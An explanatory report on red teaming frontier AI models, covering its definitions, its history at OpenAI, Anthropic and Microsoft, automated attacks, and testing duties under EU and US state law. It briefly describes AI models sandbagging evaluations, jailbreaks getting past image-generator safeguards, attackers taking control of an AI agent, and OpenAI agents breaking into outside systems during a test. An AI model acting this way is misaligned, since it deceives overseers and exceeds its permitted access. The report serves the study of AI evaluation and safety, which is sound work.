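# Voluntary red teaming of frontier AI models and the shortage of expert testers

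## What is red teaming of an AI model, and who does it?

Red teaming of an AI model is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or weaknesses in the system. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red team their frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They publish some of the results in a system card, which is released with the model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers began red teaming before any law required it. Much of the testing depends on domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the field being tested, such as virology, nuclear security or child protection.

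The term "red teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security then borrowed it for exercises in which people with offensive hacking skills try to break into a specific physical or digital target, according to a 2025 post on AI testing by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It is fairly clear whether a break-in has succeeded, but "breaking" a language model is vaguer because someone must first decide which outputs count as a failure. The official American definition leaves that decision open. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the national standards institute, NIST, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *What is red teaming?*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose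 members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, uses a definition that covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's answers.

An ordinary laboratory question shows how red teaming differs from related kinds of testing. A chemist asks a model how to purify benzoic acid by recrystallisation, a standard exercise for students. The correct procedure is to dissolve the impure solid in as little near-boiling water as possible, filter off whatever stays solid, let the liquid cool slowly so that crystals form, collect them, rinse them with a little ice-cold water and dry them. A developer could build several tests on this question and would learn something different from each.

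### Benchmarks, elicitation, probing and stress tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, usually by a program. The benzoic acid question would be one of hundreds, perhaps rewritten as a choice between four solvents so that a program can mark it. The developer gets a percentage and can compare it with last year's model or a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes this kind of comparison, at scale and over time, as the purpose of a benchmark. But a model could pick "water" every time and still write a bad procedure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. It adds that scores lose value once test questions leak into the training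 data or the benchmark becomes a target.

Capability elicitation means finding the most a model can do on a task. Testers would put the benzoic acid question in many phrasings, connect the model to a search engine or other software, perhaps train it further on chemistry texts, and keep the procedure that worked best. They would usually remove the safeguards first, because a model that refuses to answer shows little of what it can do. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or account checks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing such work on a particular kind of misuser, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than on an attacker with unlimited resources. Even then, testers may underestimate the model, since it may perform below its capabilities on evaluations, potentially to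 avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sandbagging".

In expert probing, domain experts ask a model open-ended questions to judge what it can do. The chemist would work through the whole purification with the model as if she were at the bench. She might report that no crystals have appeared and see whether it suggests scratching the inside of the flask or adding a seed crystal, both sensible remedies. She would then judge how useful the help was and which users it would help.

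OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes panels of this sort in biology. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company gave experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts tried out their own biological scenarios from beginning to end, then scored how much the model could help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

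Those scores concern uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have. An expert's score is an informed estimate of uplift. Measuring it would require giving one group of beginners the model and another group only a web search, then comparing their crystals. Red teaming seldom includes that comparison. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools. The trial guidelines avoid "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes an improvement, and a model can make no difference to its users or leave them worse off.

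Stress testing is the part of red teaming that tries to make a specific safeguard fail. Suppose the developer has trained the model to refuse all questions about purifying benzoic acid, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. The tester keeps asking, in altered or disguised forms, until the model helps or time runs out. An input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should refuse is called a jailbreak. If the tester finds one, the developer learns roughly where the safeguard fails. Otherwise, the developer learns only that this tester found no jailbreak in this version of the model in the time available. CSET says that red teaming in general can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so a result applies only to the specific conditions tested and does not assure safety.

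A successful jailbreak also doesn't show whether the chemistry is correct. The tester gets an answer that the model should have withheld, but following it might ruin the sample. CSET suggests, as one possible remedy, testing the model both with and without its safeguards. In the benzoic acid case, the comparison would show whether the guarded model had withheld a good procedure or a useless one, provided that someone present could tell the difference.

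### One name for several activities

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that expert probing "is different from red teaming, which aims to stress test specific safeguards". It added in a footnote that red teaming also supplies data for building later evaluations. The distinction is useful because whether a model can write a correct procedure is a separate question from whether it will do so for a stranger, and a developer can get a reassuring answer to one and an alarming answer to the other.

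OpenAI used the term differently a year earlier. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described external red teaming as work with domain experts to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks. Its examples included scientists who assessed how well the o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols, which looks much more like probing under the 2025 wording. Anthropic's practice also combines the two. In 2023 it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who, according to the Frontier Model Forum, extensively probed its model under the heading "frontier threats red teaming".

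CSET complains that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, or use "red teaming" to imply that somebody is measuring a specific aspect of the model's performance. In an earlier piece, *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET said that applying the term to all kinds of AI testing is often misleading, and warned that a legal testing requirement without an agreed definition would be wide open to interpretation. The practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also disagree about what the term means. Staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk management expert likened it to moderating harmful content in advance.

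"Red teaming" is commonly used in its wide sense, which covers stress testing and other adversarial searches for harm. "Experts red teamed the model" could therefore mean that the experts attacked its safeguards, assessed its abilities with the safeguards off, or did some of both.

### Who does the testing, and with what

Two choices describe most exercises: whether the testers work for the developer, and whether people or programs write the attacks.

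Internal red teaming is testing by the developer's own staff. Ahmad and colleagues say it suits early stages, when the company is still working out where to look, and cases where legal or intellectual property concerns keep outsiders away. Internal testers need not be security specialists. Microsoft, for example, drew on more than 50 employees from across the company for its Bing chat product.

In external red teaming, a developer gives outsiders access to a model so they can test it. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these outsiders include individuals with adversarial skill or relevant domain knowledge, academic groups, and firms that sell red teaming as a service. Some are third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, such as METR and SecureBio, whose evaluations OpenAI has used. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the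 developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Geography also narrows the pool of testers. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) acknowledges that most of the company's red teaming took place in English and typically from the perspective of people based in the United States.

Letting outsiders test a model carries a risk, because testing can create information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Examples include notes on how a model helped with a weapon or on a jailbreak that few people know. Developers have to control who sees such findings and when.

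In manual red teaming, a person writes prompts, reads the answers and decides what to try next. In automated red teaming, AI models or programs write the attacks and often grade the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes an early Google DeepMind experiment in which one language model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The experiment produced about 500,000 questions, far more than any team would write by hand. Many exercises combine manual and automated red teaming. People find a few prompts that expose a problem, and a model turns them into hundreds or thousands of variations.

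If one program sends a model a stored set of attacks and another counts the successes, the developer has something close to a benchmark, an automated test with a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the more automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

Much of the published research on red teaming is about automated methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works and counted 190 automated methods and 38 manual exercises. These counts cover published research and may not match how developers spend their testing time. The expertise that red-teaming instructions called for ranged from none, through crowdworkers, to licensed professionals.

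People also shape automated red teaming, because they write the instructions for it. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions by varying only them, keeping the attacking model and attack method fixed, across 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. A developer that reports a success rate without the instructions therefore leaves out part of its method.

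### What developers want from outside testers

OpenAI gives four purposes for external red teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues give an example for most of them. One purpose is to discover new risks. While testing GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally produced output that imitated the user's voice. Another is to stress test safeguards, which OpenAI calls mitigations. Testers of the DALL-E image generators found a type of substitute description that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

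Outsiders also add knowledge that the company lacks in fields such as law, medicine, regional politics and laboratory safety. The remaining purpose is independent assessment, which is meant to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This independence has limits. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. But assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish.

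The benzoic acid question could serve all four purposes, depending on who asks it and how. A tester who doesn't know chemistry could use it for some of them. Getting around the refusal takes persistence and skill with prompts, and anyone can notice an odd voice in a spoken answer, but the domain knowledge has to come from a chemist.

### What only the chemist can judge

Suppose the model's answer is to dissolve the solid in plenty of boiling water, plunge the flask straight into ice, and rinse the crystals with ethanol. A program can record that the model answered instead of refusing, and check that it named the solvent listed in the answer key. A tester who doesn't know chemistry can see that the answer is clear, confident and complete.

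The chemist sees three mistakes. Too much water keeps part of the product dissolved, sudden cooling traps impurities in the crystals, and benzoic acid dissolves readily in ethanol, so the rinse may carry much of the product through the filter. A grader could also catch these errors with an answer key, but only if a chemist had anticipated them and written them in.

She can also judge which mistakes are more serious. A beginner who used too much water could boil some of it off and try again, but one who rinsed with ethanol might lose most of the sample without knowing why. She can tell which gaps a beginner could fill from any textbook and which would stop the work. This helps her estimate whether the model would bring a beginner closer to clean crystals than a web search would. If she questions the ethanol and the model suggests another solvent, she can judge whether the new advice is right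 or only sounds more careful.

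## Why did developers adopt red teaming before any law required it?

Developers adopted red teaming mainly because they had no better way to find out what a new model would do. This explanation has the most evidence, though fear of misuse, commercial interest and the prospect of regulation all seem to have played some part. Company staff and online pieceworkers did much of the early testing. By the end of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for experts, such as chemists, who could tell whether a model's answer would actually work.

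### Staff, crowds and the first outside experts

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a critical study of the practice by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports that the team looked for security holes and for failures such as offensive or false output. In 2020 OpenAI led a group of authors from companies, universities and non-profits who discussed red teaming as one way to verify developers' claims about the safety of their systems.

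OpenAI's own testing was still modest. The company made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3, a 2020 text model, and Codex, a 2021 code-writing model. Ahmad and colleagues mention these in a footnote as groundwork for the external testing that followed. OpenAI later said its red teaming grew out of internal adversarial testing, so staff probably did most of this early work.

In 2022 three developers each tried a different kind of tester. Google DeepMind used a language model to write test questions for a chat version of its model Gopher, looking for offensive language, leaked data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups. It published the experiment in February. The argument for automation was that manual testing depends on the tester's creativity and can miss something critical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the machine-written questions drew out offensive replies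 about as well as, or better than, questions people had written for earlier research.

OpenAI dates its external red teaming from DALL-E 2, an image generator it previewed in April 2022. It chose expert testers according to their fields, and they examined risks such as bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit pictures. They also considered copyright and trademarks, which never came up when Anthropic tested its own models with a crowd that year.

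Anthropic recruited 324 red teamers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The instructions told them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. After each message, workers saw two possible answers and picked the worse one. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Paying by the set rewarded speed, and some workers reused a single template, changing one or two words each time.

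Workers attacked models of three sizes with different kinds of protection. One kind of model wrote sixteen answers and showed the worker only the two that a scoring program ranked least harmful. It was the hardest to attack, though often because it gave evasive answers. Another kind was trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. By the scoring program's measure, larger models of this kind were harder to attack. The scoring program was trained on the workers' choices between pairs of answers, so the workers were supplying training data as well as finding faults.

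When three reviewers rated the success of a sample of 1,000 of the crowd's attacks, they and the original attackers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the five-point ratings were reduced to yes or no. Some workers had also asked about weapons or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. No worker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on programs. Ganguli and colleagues thought that domain experts might have tried, and suggested asking specialist organisations to test in their own fields.

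Anthropic explained in 2024 why it had hired a crowd to red team its models. In mid-2022, standards for red teaming language models barely existed, and Anthropic had not yet released its assistant, Claude. The work was pure research, so Anthropic let people in a controlled setting follow their own judgement instead of assigning them specific threats.

Developers took different paths to expert red teaming. Anthropic, roughly speaking, began with crowd workers, saw their limits and moved on to experts. But months before Anthropic published its crowd study, OpenAI already had experts testing DALL-E 2.

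### The GPT-4 cohort

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside testers the same month. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 recruits, while OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* mentions "more than 50 experts". The figures may differ because some experts gave advice or did separate evaluations without being red teamers, but this is a guess.

OpenAI recruited testers with research or work experience in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare, a much broader range than a weapons review would need. It picked these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems there and partly because users were showing more interest in them.

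OpenAI gave the experts an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions but had few safety measures, and then newer versions as it added safeguards. It did not concentrate on the base model, which had only been trained to predict text, because domain experts had found it hard to use effectively. OpenAI tested in rounds, starting with the areas where it guessed the worst risks lay and adjusting as it went.

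Testers found that GPT-4, without safeguards, could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal acts than earlier models. When combined with outside data, it could also help someone try to identify private individuals. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI trained the launch version to refuse more requests and added programs that detect misuse, but said that many risks remained.

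Microsoft ran its own tests in parallel. It learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and expected its product teams to want it, so it gathered more than 20 employees with backgrounds in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields. They tested the model before Microsoft had added any protections, looking for as many kinds of failure as possible. Microsoft also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about what they saw. The larger staff exercise on Bing Chat followed in weekly rounds, with Microsoft's protections in place. It was more targeted because the first group had already listed risks, but it still revealed new ones.

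### Specialists and promises in 2023

Anthropic's 2023 work with biosecurity experts differed from its crowd study. The experts and the company first agreed on which threats mattered, which obstacles an attacker would face and which tasks would show that a model could help overcome them. The experts then questioned the model at length, and Anthropic turned what they learned into repeatable tests. The experts spent about 150 hours in total over six months, or about six hours a week.

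Anthropic used specialists because one alarming answer proves little. It argued that a model adds substantially to a national security risk only if it gives precise and reliable information across many separate tasks, and someone has to judge each of them. Anthropic taught the experts how to get past the model's refusals and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that covers ordinary users. The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied.

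In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and three other companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The promise was not legally binding. The four named companies founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. By then OpenAI had been using outside testers for more than a year and Anthropic had been publishing its methods for almost as long, so these two were mostly promising to continue what they already did. President Biden's executive order brought red teaming into federal policy that October.

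For GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that interprets images, OpenAI again combined stress testing by its own staff with external expert red teaming, according to its *GPTV System Card*. It also tried to recruit experts more systematically. Until then it had recruited people before each major release. In 2023 it invited applications, due by 1 December, to a standing Red Teaming Network whose members it could call on at any stage of a model's development.

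The invitation listed more than twenty fields, including biology, child safety, finance, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages). OpenAI required expertise in a relevant field but did not require experience with AI or technical skill. Members might contribute as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI warned them that the work might stay confidential indefinitely.

Testing by non-specialists continued, most visibly at a public event during the DEF CON hacker conference that August. But developers now wanted subject experts to test for the risks that worried them most. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for looking outside the company: no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every relevant field.

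### Weighing the motives

In practical terms, developers adopted red teaming because ordinary tests suited these models badly. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testers help where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows the system well enough to design one. They were describing their own company's practice, which they had reason to present favorably, but the practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed, most of them anonymously, gave a similar account. One, who worked on AI safety in industry, said red teaming was meant to make up for the lack of good evaluations. Others observed that people can ask a general-purpose model anything, and that its developers do not fully know what is in its training data and cannot foresee every use.

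In earlier research, Anthropic had found an easy way to make a model less toxic by showing it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The improvement was clear on fixed sets of test prompts. But in Anthropic's crowd study, the method gave almost no more protection against live attackers than a single sample conversation that only showed the model how to hold a dialogue. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this may be because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people who could adapt as they went. A developer relying on the benchmark alone would have thought its model much better protected than it was.

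This explains why developers wanted open-ended testing, but fear of misuse better explains why they began asking about pathogens. Their choice of testers supports this explanation. OpenAI recruited specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risk for GPT-4, and Anthropic spent six months on biology alone. Anthropic concluded that future models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work in biology, perhaps within two or three years, and began setting up a process for reporting such risks to other developers. Such a warning may also advertise how capable the product is, but a company interested only in publicity would hardly need 150 hours of specialists' time.

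Fear of misuse is a weaker explanation for how the practice began. Microsoft's team in 2018 focused on offensive and false output, and Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly tried to provoke insults, prejudice and incitement to violence. Such output embarrasses a company as well as hurting people.

Developers had commercial motives for red teaming. Microsoft started testing GPT-4 because it expected to build products on the model. One responsible-AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his company needed a higher standard for text its model writes than for text its users post, since people may take the model's words as the company's own. Ahmad and colleagues list greater public trust among the benefits of external red teaming.

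Reputation is hard to defend as the main cause, partly because of the timing. The public argument over chatbots took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then OpenAI had tested DALL-E 2 with outsiders and begun recruiting for GPT-4, and Anthropic had published its crowd study. Public alarm may have helped the practice spread, but it came too late to have started it. Red teaming can also produce findings that damage a company's reputation. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings, which may be offensive or embarrassing. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company to test its models but keep the results private. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the GPT-4 exercise may be a small example of this reluctance. It follows OpenAI's wording closely but says that "some risks" remained where OpenAI had written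 "many".

The best evidence about the convictions of the people involved is again Anthropic's 2022 study, which the company carried out before it had a product to protect. It then released the attacks for others to study, after weighing the danger that someone would use them to train a more harmful model. This seems to be more than public relations. But the workers' choices also trained a scoring program that would be useful in any assistant Anthropic might later sell. Either concern for safety or commercial ambition could have led the company to approve the project, and published papers cannot show which motive prevailed.

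Developers wanted to influence the rules. In 2024 Anthropic asked policymakers to fund technical standards at NIST, support independent testing bodies, create a certification scheme for red teaming firms and encourage companies to admit vetted outside testers. OpenAI described its methods to NIST while the agency was drafting guidance. The American government also seems to have taken some of its wording from developers. The 2020 report that OpenAI led defined red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system, and OpenAI used that definition again for GPT-4. The government's definition begins with nearly the same words.

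It is harder to show that developers hoped to prevent regulation. The most obvious evidence is the July 2023 promises, because voluntary commitments can make a law look less urgent. Anthropic also asked governments to encourage outside testing, which is weaker than asking them to require it. Yet Anthropic also asked for certification and publicly funded testing bodies, which would bring it more scrutiny, and OpenAI called its expert network a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits. These positions fit better with wanting rules that resemble what the companies already do than with wanting no rules.

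### The critics' reading

Singh and colleagues focus on who does the work and who decides, more than on what developers intended. They place red teaming in a longer history of technology companies relying on outsiders to find faults in their products. From the mid-2000s, internet companies released software in rapid cycles and did less testing before launch. They relied instead on hackers who earned a bounty for each bug, users who flagged offensive posts, and low-cost contract workers who reviewed those posts. When AI developers hired experts on short contracts and crowdworkers by the task in 2022, they were using methods the industry already knew.

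This account is compatible with the developers' own, but less flattering. OpenAI describes red teaming as a new method for new kinds of system. But one security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much of what companies called red teaming was normal checking they should have done before release anyway. He thought red teams were for finding things nobody had considered.

Singh and colleagues object mainly to an imbalance of power. Public red teaming events let people evaluate a system that a company has already built, but give them no say in what it builds. They want testers to examine the organisation behind a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's answers to prompts. They still see value in such events, which they think also teach people how to live with these systems. One of the two organisations behind their study helped host the DEF CON event.

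The objection is weaker for the experts OpenAI hired for GPT-4, who saw early versions and whose findings led to changes before launch. But they influenced only the safeguards, because the model had finished training by the time OpenAI began to recruit them. OpenAI also decided which fields to cover and whom to invite. It acknowledged that the people it chose typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment method probably favoured the risks that most concerned academics and AI companies.

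## How much of this testing is still voluntary?

Developers still make most decisions about this testing themselves. As of December 2026, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but American federal law does not. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and will not have to test its model themselves.

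A law can require a developer to test what its model can do, to publish information about its methods or results, or to let outsiders run tests or check its work. A developer may have one of these duties without the others. The duty to publish, for example, applies even if the developer can report only that no outsider took part.

| Law | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Duty to admit outsiders |
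|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No, but developers must document their tests | Only through a voluntary code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Developers must assess catastrophic risks by a method they choose | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | Much as in California | Yes | Yes, for an annual audit of compliance |
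| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, they regulate the auditors |

### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States had a federal reporting duty for less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of very large models report their training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government. The reports did not go to the public, and the order gave outside testers no right to take part in the tests.

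President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That left the companies' voluntary promises of July 2023.

### Europe's duty to test, and a way around outside testers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce the risks. The article does not specify which fields to test, how long to spend or who should do the work.

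Much of that detail is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one chapter of a longer code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the whole code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Developers that don't sign must still test their models. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

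Signatories promise that their testing teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger being tested. Under the Code, testers can show this expertise with a relevant doctorate or equivalent research experience, a recognised evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in the field. Testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Signatories must also test how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and other attacks.

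They also promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless one of two exceptions applies. One covers a model that is no riskier than an earlier model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different danger. This exception should rarely apply when a developer releases its most capable model yet.

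The remaining exception is for developers that look for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any. They must have searched early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified the evaluators they identified. The public call is only an example, and the Code sets no minimum length for a search. A developer that uses this exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight that uncertainty should get.

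Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and secure ways of handling information. They must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator can be an organisation, so a group could pair a virologist with someone who knows how to test models, but a virologist working alone would probably not qualify. These requirements keep developers from appointing sympathetic but unqualified evaluators. They also make a search more likely to fail, and a failed search releases the developer from its promise, so a shortage of testers does not have to delay a European release. The wording also seems to cover a search that failed because good evaluators turned down the terms.

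### What the American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mainly requires AI developers to publish information. Its text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The framework must describe their approach to using third parties to assess those risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law apparently allows them to use none.

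SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every new model breaks the law if it skips that testing. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

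An earlier draft of the law would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the version that passed has no audit requirement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the late date was meant to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as very similar to the California and Illinois laws, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. All three laws make developers publish and follow a risk framework, publish transparency reports, and send state officials their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent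 audits.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes each failure and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to two state offices. A developer that skips the audit can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For a company just large enough for the act to apply, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

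An auditor could confirm that a developer had asked a chemist to test its model, as it promised in its framework, without learning what she found. The audit would still be useful because it would expose a developer that never asked one. But Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so from 2028 the audits may occupy some of the people who could otherwise test models.

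California passed two more laws in September 2026. They regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to have audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". Another committee analysis from the California State Assembly calls these "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

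From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to be registered with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. These restrictions make audits more independent but rule out some of the people who know a company's systems best.

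On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier developers. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had opposed the laws because they would add California's own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Congress could therefore make testing compulsory with the support of at least one company that would have to comply.

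### Testing by agreement

For now, American and British government testers depend on agreements with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The work includes joint red teaming of safeguards against biological misuse.

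In July 2025 OpenAI also worked with CAISI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI's specialists found two new weaknesses that they first thought were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the weaknesses with another type of attack and took control about half the time. The result depended on people who knew both computer security and AI agents. CAISI had early access to the product but red teamed it only after its release, so even a productive agreement may not yield findings before launch.

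Some private testing now covers models that the public cannot use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which private details it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases. This helps catch risks that arise while a company is using a model internally earlier than a test just before launch would.

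The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leaves the timing of outside assessments to developers. Its guidance is that they "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". As in Illinois, an auditor of internal controls has a different job from a red teamer.

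### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators get more access inside a developer than any of these laws requires. The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

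OpenAI had already tried a small version. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

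#### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. It pays Accenture directly. The two companies also have a joint business group, part of a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it has been discussing pilots with non-profits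 that would use their own money.

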